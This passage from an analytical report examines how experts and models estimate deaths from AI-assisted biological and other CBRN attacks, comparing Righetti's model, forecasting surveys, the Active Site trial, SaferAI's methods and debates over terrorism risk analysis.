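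In the appendix's instructions to reviewers, Righetti warns that most of the expected damage may come from unlikely outcomes. The example is an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths (the appendix mistakenly gives 1.4 million), and 96% of it comes from the least likely outcome.

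The median and the average are both valid summaries of the simulation. The median is less sensitive to the extreme tail, which nobody can estimate well. But comparing expected deaths with the cost of safeguards requires the average, and the published figures are too low for that purpose.

### Which changes matter most?

Righetti also varies the inputs for graduates while keeping everything else at the baseline.

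| Graduates' laboratory success | Graduates' motivation, per million per year | Attacks per year by graduates | Deaths per year, from Righetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.0016 | About 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.016 | Under 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.05 | Under 33,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 | Over 100,000 |

A tenfold rise in graduates' ability has a limited effect by itself because few of them want to attack anyone. When their ability and the share who want to attack both rise, attacks by graduates increase more than 300-fold.

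The last row illustrates how the factors interact and is not a likely future. A rate of one per million would mean about 20 graduates a year trying to start an epidemic. It is three times the rate of murder-suicide among airline pilots, and Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably at least ten times rarer than that.

A smaller interaction is quite plausible, though, because better AI could raise both ability and motivation. It could also remove several technical obstacles at once. Anterola and colleagues use Righetti's idea of layered barriers to make this point about automated laboratory equipment. An analyst who changes one input at a time would miss these effects.

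Righetti's most severe scenario adds a third threshold, in which AI or other tools also help identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. The number of people able to attack stays at 981,000, the published figure for the first AI scenario. Escalation rises from 20% to 30%, and the average death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million.

The median result is 52,000 deaths a year, compared with 14,000 without the third threshold. Most of the difference comes from deadlier epidemics, because the chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3% a year. The new 90% interval for the toll reaches 100 million deaths, so this scenario depends even more than the others on events for which there is almost no historical evidence. Righetti values the increase of 50,000 deaths a year over the baseline at about $440 billion.

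### What did the reviewers think?

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on the review, and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each. They estimated every input, saw the result calculated from their estimates, and then gave a final judgement that could differ from it. They could also revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's.

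| Median estimate | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | Six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, with AI | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The experts started with a higher death toll than Righetti, but AI raised their median by only 2,000 deaths a year, a sixth of Righetti's increase. They thought AI would raise the number of people able to attack from 75,000 to 350,000, well below Righetti's 981,000. If AI also helped identify viruses, their median rose to 68,000 deaths a year, above Righetti's 52,000.

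The rise in the median from 5,000 to 7,000 deaths a year is hard to interpret, because it is much smaller than the rise in the experts' median chance of an epidemic, which tripled. This may be because Righetti took the median of each answer separately, and with only six experts, different people may be in the middle for different questions. Both ends of the experts' typical range also rose proportionally more than the median, the lower from 58 deaths a year to 500 and the upper from 237,000 to 550,000.

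Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest. For some inputs, one reviewer's 90% interval did not overlap another's. Some thought the cost of equipment and materials would limit what AI could do, and one did not see AI "solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor". Another thought AI would have a stronger effect than most people expect.

Both groups of reviewers also thought the chance of escalation should depend on who the attacker is. Righetti uses 20% for everyone. If it were 20% for biology PhDs and 10% for the other groups, the baseline would fall only slightly, from 0.16% to 0.14% a year. The figure with AI would fall from 1.1% to 0.7%, close to the reviewers' 0.6%. It would fall more than the baseline because most of the people whom AI makes capable are not experts.

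The expert reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it appears, because they read a draft explaining Righetti's reasoning before making their own estimates. People who see a number first tend to give estimates close to it, which is called anchoring. Righetti acknowledges this as a drawback of giving reviewers detailed information. The reviewers were also a convenience sample, although Righetti deliberately included people with different published views.

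The survey by Williams and colleagues avoids some of this problem, because most of its respondents gave their forecasts without seeing Righetti's. According to Righetti, the survey's closest comparable result was an annual risk that rose from 0.3% to about 2%, though these figures also included epidemics caused by laboratory accidents. The survey is not an independent check either, because Righetti helped to write it, used its answers as evidence for several inputs, and recruited the five superforecasters from its respondents.

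### What the model leaves out

Righetti describes the results as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems this capable, because the model covers only one way of misusing them. The model excludes states and groups of more than five people, so it would not count Aum Shinrikyo. It also excludes chemical weapons, toxins and microbes that do not spread from person to person.

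Leaving out weapons that do not spread may make little difference to expected deaths from lone attackers. Righetti calculates that such attacks would have to kill more than 100 people each and happen more than ten times a year to reach 1,000 deaths annually. Leaving out larger groups matters more because they could use methods that are beyond an individual, although AI might add less to their chances of success since they already have some of the skills a novice lacks.

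An outbreak that killed 9,000 people would also count as zero, because it would not meet the definition of an epidemic. The main results leave out illness and economic damage too. The estimate of economic damage in an appendix is about $570,000 per death, which would add only 7% to the cost of $8.75 million per death.

The figures could be too high for the attacks that the model covers, even if they are a lower bound on all biological risk. If the true rate of motivation is a thirtieth of the rate in the model, as Righetti's own appendix suggests, the estimate for lone attackers is far too high.

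The AI scenarios also assume that nobody adds further safeguards. Righetti assumed this so that companies and governments could see the value of adding them. Righetti says that measures such as filtering dangerous requests, removing hazardous material from training data, and restricting access to models could reduce the risk substantially, but the report gives no estimate of the risk with such measures in place.

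Defences outside the AI companies could also reduce deaths. Because the factors multiply, halving operational success for all three groups would halve expected deaths with or without AI, saving about 1,000 lives a year at the published baseline and 7,000 in the first AI scenario. Faster vaccines would reduce deaths in each epidemic, and AI might help to develop them, but the model includes only the ways AI helps the attacker.

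## How good are expert forecasts of these risks?

Righetti based several of the model's inputs on expert judgement, and the model's reviewers also relied on judgement. Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI-assisted epidemic, because none has happened. But researchers can score forecasts on related questions, such as how soon AI would match virologists on a test or how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. They can also review older CBRN attack forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

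### What experts predicted in 2025

The survey Righetti drew on came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. For it, Williams and colleagues questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

All the forecasters estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026, and for other scenarios that added safeguards.

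| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but they are demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a package in which leading developers keep their models' weights private and protect the models against misuse, and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Several developers currently publish their weights.

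These answers give one point on the exceedance curve, not the expected number of deaths. A rise of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The true figure would be higher because many such epidemics would kill far more than 100,000 people.

Most respondents thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Williams and colleagues think AI had probably also gained a second ability on their list, the ability to give strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

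An expert who gave both median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the virology result arrived, must have thought the result had at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Once it arrived, that expert would have to either accept a fivefold higher risk or decide that the test mattered less than they had thought, so the experts' estimate may not now be 1.5%.

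A later survey supports the second response. Its respondents answered a slightly broader question after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median was still 0.3%. One possible reason for the difference is that people who imagined AI passing the test by early 2026 also imagined it advancing quickly in everything else, so their 1.5% reflected that whole scenario rather than the effect of one test score.

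### How forecasters did on the laboratory trial

The later survey also asked for predictions that researchers could check within months. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the main result of the Active Site trial. In that trial, novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with or without AI.

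| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was to learn. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and one trial is limited evidence. The trial's designers, who had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, did no better than most of the forecasters.

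The virologists expected AI to multiply the success rate by only 1.3 (last column), which is closer to the actual ratio than the superforecasters' 2.0. It is also almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated when they combined all the tasks. Since the ratio matters more for estimating harm, the virologists may have made the most useful forecast, even though their headline forecast was the worst.

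The trial was small, so it supports only limited criticism of these forecasts. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for the group's true success rate. The overall median forecast of 27% was clearly too high, and the superforecasters' 16% was somewhat too high. The trial therefore showed that forecasters overestimated what novices with AI could do in eight weeks, but not how much they overestimated the factor by which AI increased novices' chance of success.

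The two surveys found errors in opposite directions. Forecasters expected AI to do well on a virology test years later than it did, and then expected it to help novices more than it did. Assuming that experts always underestimate AI, or always overestimate it, therefore wouldn't correct both errors.

### What the result did to forecasts of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, again including accidents. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

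Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also estimated the risk given hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, compared with 5% of those using the internet alone, it was 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore raised the estimated risk only a little more than twofold.

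A simple formula comes close to all three answers. It assumes that part of the risk is fixed and the rest is proportional to novices' success rate:

**yearly risk = 0.2% + 0.1% × (success rate with AI ÷ 5%)**

This gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. On this reading, novices account for about a third of the risk when 5% of them succeed, and the fixed part comes from accidents, states and trained scientists. In Righetti's model, people without biology doctorates account for a similar share, about a quarter of the baseline risk. The similarity is only suggestive, because that model leaves out accidents and states.

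The forecasters' answers are not fully consistent. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed but put the risk at 0.3%. For that success rate, the formula gives a risk of about 0.7%. Medians of separate questions need not agree, but the gap suggests that many respondents had not connected their view of novices with their view of epidemics until someone asked them to.

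The forecasters' median prediction was that in an actual repeat of the trial, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Both numbers could be too low, because 2026 AI models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and forecasters' earlier predictions about the virology test were years too late.

### Why accuracy on the trial is weak evidence about epidemics

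The people who predicted the trial best may not be reliable forecasters of epidemics. Parry and colleagues used 12 questions with known answers to identify the 15 most accurate forecasters. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards.

That is lower than the figure for the whole group, but the 15 still disagreed widely about the risk, even though they had predicted the trial well. Before the results, the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a roughly 70-fold difference.

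Predicting the trial's result requires a sense of how quickly beginners learn laboratory work. Predicting an outbreak also requires judging several things the trial did not test: how many people want to cause one, whether they would evade the police, how a disease would spread and how often laboratories have accidents.

Forecasts of very small probabilities are also hard to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.3% and another puts it at 0.005%. A year without an outbreak favours the second, but only by odds of 1.003 to 1, and it would take about a thousand such years to reach 20 to 1. A single outbreak would favour the first by 60 to 1, but the warning would then be too late. Superforecasters earn their records mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two and have much less extreme probabilities, so those records are little evidence of whether they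 can tell a risk of 1 in 300 from one of 1 in 20,000.

The forecasters' answers moved much closer together in the second round, but by then they had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement. Agreement also does not show that the forecasts were accurate, which would require scoring them against outcomes.

### What happened to the forecasts of 2005

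An older set of forecasts can now be checked against events. In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent a survey to 132 experts in security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported their estimates for four kinds of attack anywhere in the world. We calculated the last row of the table by assuming that the four are independent.

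| Attack | Within 5 years: median | Within 5 years: average | Within 10 years: median | Within 10 years: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorism | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorism | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |
| At least one of the four | 48% | 61% | 67% | 80% |

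None of these attacks had happened by 2024, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The sarin attacks in Syria do not count because a government carried them out, and the question was about terrorists. The 2007 chlorine truck bombs in Iraq come closer to qualifying, though the explosions caused most of the deaths. The survey did not define "major" or "numerous fatalities", so a respondent could argue that those bombings count.

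Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor, which is a little harsh on the forecasts. A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Even if the ten-year averages had been exactly right, there would have been a 20% chance of no attack, or 33% using the medians. The case against the survey is stronger if the five-year estimates are applied to each of the four five-year periods from 2005 to 2025, because the chance of no attack then falls to 7% using the medians and 2% using the averages. But the respondents weren't asked about the later years.

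Some individuals were plainly wrong. Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year nuclear question gave a probability of 100%.

Many respondents also seem to have used 50% to mean "I don't know". Across the eight questions about attacks, about 12% of answers were between 50% and 59%, compared with roughly 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges. If the true risk is a few per cent, a handful of such answers can raise the average a lot, which is one reason most of the averages in the table are higher than the medians.

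The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. Michael Krepon, who took part in the survey, looked back at it in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). He explained the pessimism by citing the political scientist Richard Betts's remark that the people interested in the question are those inclined to worry about it. The journalist Carl Bialik suspected that arms experts also had an incentive to give high estimates, because a greater risk makes their knowledge more valuable.

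Both suspicions could apply to surveys about AI. Williams and colleagues recruited some of their experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity and from think tanks that work on biological threats. Their superforecasters had no such professional stake but gave similar answers. This is evidence against a large bias of this kind, though it does not show that either group was right.

Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but many later users ignored the warning. The report suggested that the combined risk of any of the attacks was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where those figures came from, though multiplying the medians, as in the table, gives results close to both. In a separate appendix on how people cited the survey, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote a news headline that gave the 70% as the chance of a nuclear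 terrorist act and an academic paper that treated the estimates as risks to the United States alone.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

Booker and colleagues recommend that future surveys define their terms, ask for ranges as well as single numbers, and record the reasoning behind each answer. Structured expert judgement is the general name for methods that do this, and engineers have long used them for nuclear safety. SaferAI has adapted one to AI. Murray and colleagues describe six steps, which SaferAI first tried on cyberattacks:

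1. **Choose scenarios.** Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave up to 560 possibilities, which SaferAI narrowed to nine.
2. **Break each scenario into quantities,** following the basic equation, with a separate chance of success for each step.
3. **Estimate those quantities without AI,** using past incidents where possible.
4. **Choose a test** whose tasks resemble the steps of the attack.
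5. **Ask experts** how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the test's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the answers** with a Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step uses the test results to estimate risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts put the chance of completing one step of an attack at 30% if AI can solve the 10 easiest tasks, and at 50% if it can solve the 20 easiest. The estimate for a new model that solves the 15 easiest would then be about 40%. The experts don't have to meet again for each new model, provided the test still has tasks that the model can't do.

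SaferAI questions experts using a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone. The experts then discuss their differences and answer again, and the researchers combine the second answers. Answering alone first reduces the danger that everyone copies the most confident person.

The exercise for a single scenario involved nine cybersecurity experts, lasted eight weeks and cost $10,000, so SaferAI also tried prompting language models to play the experts. The models' probabilities were reasonably close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were more conservative. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 22 specialists, points out that this approach is circular, because the systems being assessed would help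 estimate their own risk.

In a small test of human judgment, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they gave a reviewer, along with their explanations, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, and it shows that an expert can spot a wrong estimate, which is easier than making an accurate one.

The method will be harder to apply to CBRN weapons. Cybersecurity has frequent incidents to learn from and a widely used catalogue of attack steps. Jackson and colleagues note that CBRN has no equivalent catalogue. A hacking test also resembles real hacking more closely than a written biology test resembles laboratory work. The trial showed that informed people can be far wrong about how much AI's abilities will help a novice in the laboratory.

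SaferAI has announced that it is extending the method to CBRN risks. The research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that SaferAI also belongs to a group that will supply threat models, tests and assessments of leading AI models to the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for such models. Neither effort appears to have produced a public estimate of CBRN harm.

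### Should experts estimate the steps or the total?

An analyst could use the same experts more simply by describing a model's abilities to them in detail and asking how much harm it would cause in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys worked much like this, since respondents gave the probability of an epidemic directly.

The main argument for asking experts directly for an overall estimate is that they can account for effects that the builders of a model with fixed steps may not have thought to include. For example, more people would attempt attacks if they became more profitable, and companies and governments would respond if damage rose sharply. Jackson and colleagues add that a model built from a few chosen scenarios may understate the total risk because it omits all the others.

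Dividing the problem into steps also requires assumptions about how the steps are related. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts think AI is equally likely to be very helpful, giving each step a 90% chance of success, or nearly useless, giving each a 10% chance. The chance that all five steps succeed is half of 0.9^5 plus half of 0.1^5, or about 30%. Multiplying the average chance for each step, 50%, gives only 3%, because that treats the steps as independent when they all depend on how helpful AI is.

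Analysts could estimate how strongly each pair of quantities is related, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten. Most current models instead treat the quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

SaferAI replies that narrow questions are easier to answer and that explicit steps can be audited. Two experts who both estimate "1% a year" may be imagining quite different attacks, and experts who disagree may be unable to find out why. If they estimate each step separately, a reviewer can see that they differ on, for example, the number of attackers, and look for evidence on that. The reviewer can also use the steps to see which safeguard would reduce harm the most, which isn't possible with a single total.

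Agreement on the steps can also be misleading. If experts agree about every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the model's builders have already decided for them. Murray and colleagues accept that dividing an attack into finer steps can reduce accuracy, because experts may picture a different route at each step, and the combined result may not match any attack that could really happen.

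For CBRN weapons, the strongest argument for breaking a forecast into steps is that researchers can test some of the steps. Nobody can run an experiment on the yearly risk of an epidemic, but Active Site ran one on novices' laboratory skills and found that their success rate with AI was about a fifth of what the median forecaster expected. A model that includes this success rate as a separate number can be corrected the same day, whereas a forecaster who gave only a total has to judge how much of it depended on the mistaken rate. In the follow-up survey, 30 of 65 forecasters left their forecasts unchanged.

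Analysts can also use each approach to check the other, as in the review of Righetti's model. If an expert's total differs from the total their own inputs imply, either the expert has a reason that the model leaves out, which the analyst can add, or they answered one of the questions carelessly.

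## Can an estimate this uncertain guide decisions?

Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year could easily be ten times too high or too low. A company deciding whether to add a cheap safeguard might make the same choice anywhere in that range, but a regulator comparing a model's estimated harm with a fixed limit might not. Some critics argue that such estimates of harm from deliberate attacks mislead the people who use them.

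### Attackers choose and adapt

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a similar estimate, a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that covered 28 disease agents. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for each step of an attack, starting with the choice of target, and computer models estimated the casualties. The department planned to update the assessment every two years and use it to set spending priorities.

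The Department of Homeland Security also asked the National Academies to review the method. The review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2008), found that mathematical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support. Five of the reviewers summarised the findings for other scientists in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They reported that the committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk and advised against extending it to other CBRN weapons. The department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but this wording left it to decide which ones qualified.

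The committee's main objection was that the assessment treated a terrorist's decisions like machine failures. Unlike a pump that breaks down, an attacker looks for the moment when an attack would do the most damage. Parnell and colleagues give the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant.

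That example is only partly convincing. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack this year, and the attacker could combine any of 100 targets with any of 10 weapons. If every combination is equally likely, each has a 0.01% chance, but the total is still 10%. The mistake is to spread the probability evenly, because an attacker will look for the combination that works best. A few combinations may therefore account for nearly all of the risk.

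Brown, who was also on the Academies committee, and Cox give an example of how this can lead to a bad decision in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). An attacker can attempt attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can concentrate on one attack and cut its toll to 100,000, or split the budget and cut both tolls to 200,000. A standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so it recommends spending the whole budget on defending against B.

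But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B would work, and switch to A if it wouldn't. The table shows the expected deaths under their assumptions. In the last column, the attacker can investigate both attacks and prefers A if both would work.

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker can investigate B | Attacker can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
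| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, the option whose worst case is least bad. Here that means splitting the budget. The drawback is that twice as many people die if the attacker learns nothing.

A novice who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one is closest to the first column. An AI model that helped the novice compare plans would move them toward the columns on the right. In this example, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 60% to 72%, even though neither attack had become easier. Uplift studies that assign everyone the same task cannot detect this effect.

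Past success rates can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two kinds of attack.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who saw only the last row would protect against A, which would push attackers towards B, at which both groups do better. The overall rate for A is higher only because skilled attackers usually chose it. The historical databases of CBRN attacks also mix skilled and unskilled people. Righetti's separate estimates for PhDs, graduates and everyone else reduce the problem, but skill still varies a great deal within each group.

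There is evidence that attackers adapt. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) cites research on the metal detectors that airports installed to stop hijackings. Hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed about as many people.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the department's general approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that expected losses are "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk", and that no single method was likely to be enough. They saw "no fundamental difference" between probabilities for terrorism and for engineered systems, since both depend on what the analyst currently knows. When Brown and Cox objected, Ezell replied that they had merely "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified.

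In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that he had not addressed their examples. They argue that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know does not solve the problem if the terrorists know things the analysts do not.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Ezell is right that defenders have to act on what they know, and a probability can express uncertainty about someone else's choice. Brown and Cox use probabilities in all their examples and accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. Their criticism applies mainly to estimates that stay fixed when the defence changes. Righetti's model has this weakness because its factors do not depend on where safeguards are strong or weak. The Academies committee recommended models that calculate the attacker's choice instead of taking it as an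 input.

### Two views of nuclear terrorism

Even analysts who agree on a method can reach opposite conclusions. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumes that two groups are capable of nuclear terrorism and that each has a 30% chance per year of trying to get a weapon or the material for one. An attempt has a 20% chance of obtaining it, and a 28% chance of then ending in an explosion:

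**chance per attempt = 20% × 28% = 5.6%**

With 0.6 attempts a year, the risk of an explosion is about 3.4% a year, or 29% over ten years. Bunn estimates that one would cause $4 trillion in damage, so the expected loss is $1.17 trillion a decade.

The political scientist John Mueller also multiplies probabilities but concludes that the danger is negligible. In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), he counts 20 independent barriers, such as obtaining the uranium, recruiting specialists and keeping the project secret. A group with an even chance at each would succeed about once in a million attempts. Michael Levi, who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism*, has illustrated the other extreme with ten barriers and an 80% chance at each, which gives about a one in ten chance of success.

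The table applies Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year and $4 trillion of damage to all of these estimates.

| Assumption | Chance of success per attempt | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten barriers, 80% chance at each (Levi) | 11% | $260 billion |
| Bunn's central values | 5.6% | $130 billion |
| Twenty barriers, 50% chance at each (Mueller) | 1 in 1 million | $2.3 million |
| Twenty barriers, 33% chance at each | 1 in 3.5 billion | $690 |

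The last row probably explains a figure of one in three billion that Downes and Hobbs attribute to Mueller. They describe it as an annual probability and contrast it with fellow political scientist Graham Allison's estimate of more than one in two, a difference of nine orders of magnitude. But Mueller's figure appears to be a chance per attempt, and Bunn lists Allison's among estimates for a decade. The gap is still enormous after correcting for these differences.

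The gap between Bunn's 5.6% chance of success and Mueller's one in a million comes from assumptions that seem much closer together. Mueller gives a group a 50% chance of clearing each of 20 barriers, and raising that to 87% would roughly produce Bunn's figure. Mueller also treats the barriers as independent, so one in a million is probably too low for a group skilled enough to clear the first few.

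In an article for NDU Press (2018), Allison asked whether the 2004 estimate had been wrong, given that no attack had occurred. The absence of an attack does not settle the argument, because even at Bunn's rate there would be a 50% chance of going twenty years without one. A reply to Mueller from Harvard's Belfer Center quotes Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, as saying that this danger keeps senior leaders awake at night. His remark is evidence of how worried they are, but not of how likely an attack is.

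Bunn argues that governments do not need to know which estimate is right. Even if the risk were only 1% a decade, the expected loss would be $4 billion a year, enough to justify substantial spending on security. Bunn and Roth (2017) also say the consequences are so immense that even a small chance justifies an intensive effort. This argument holds for a 1% chance but not for every small chance. On Mueller's figures, the expected loss would be less than the cost of the guards at a single facility.

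Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning there is too little evidence for a probability to mean much. They would use models to find where experts disagree and what to research next, and would not rely on the final number. The comparison of Bunn with Mueller supports this approach, since it shows that the questions to study are the odds of getting past each barrier and whether those odds are related.

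Explicit models also make mistakes easier to find. Bunn calculates that a policy that removed 20% of the groups and cut the success rate of the rest by 40% would lower the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. That calculation mistakenly uses 3.4%, the yearly risk, instead of 5.6%, the chance that an attempt succeeds. With 5.6%, the risk falls only to about 15%, a cut of about half instead of two-thirds. If Bunn had given only the result, readers could not have found the error.

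### What nuclear regulators did with an unreliable estimate

The best-known case for using uncertain numbers comes from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen traced thousands of sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to a serious accident, and estimated the probability of each. They put the chance of a reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year.

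Critics attacked the study, especially its executive summary, which compared the risk from reactors with the risk from falling meteorites. A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

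Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had focused on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, minor malfunctions and operator errors contributed more to the risk. US power reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5%. The accident therefore suggests that the estimate was too low, although one event is weak evidence.

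The study was therefore useful for finding weak points even though its total was doubtful. Lewis's committee had also praised the method and recommended using it more widely, which the commission did after the accident. In 1986 the commission adopted numerical safety goals, including one that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death.

An analyst of AI misuse could use Righetti's model in the same way. Even if its total is badly wrong, the model shows that better evidence is needed most for the assumption that motivation doubles.

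The comparison with reactors has limits, however. Engineers can test thousands of valves and count how many stick, but nobody can count how many people would start an epidemic if they could. Failed attacks often go unrecorded, so they don't provide the steady supply of data that near misses at reactors do. AI also changes faster than reactors, which stay much the same for decades. Companies release new models every few months, so evidence about one model may be out of date before anybody has analysed it. Most importantly, attackers can read a safety study and adapt. If regulators published a list of the best-defended routes to an attack, attackers could use it to choose another.

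### Words and scenarios

Some analysts accept that attack risks are too uncertain for precise numbers but still want more structure than an unaided opinion provides. They can use words with agreed meanings. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies how wars other than those between great powers could add to catastrophic risks, including terrorism. It divides expected harm into attempts, success and severity, as in the basic equation, but describes each with the British intelligence services' probability yardstick, where "likely or probable" means 55–75% and "realistic possibility" means 40–50%.

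AI-assisted planning is judged likely to raise both the number of attempts and the success rate. There is a realistic possibility that attacks would also become more severe, though physical obstacles would limit the increase. Judgements about AI helping separate groups to coordinate are less confident, because there are no past cases.

As Kempkey and colleagues point out, these phrases describe the chance that a quantity will rise, not the size of the rise. A "likely" increase in the success rate could be an increase of 1% or a tenfold one. A government can therefore use the judgements to help decide what to investigate, but not to determine whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

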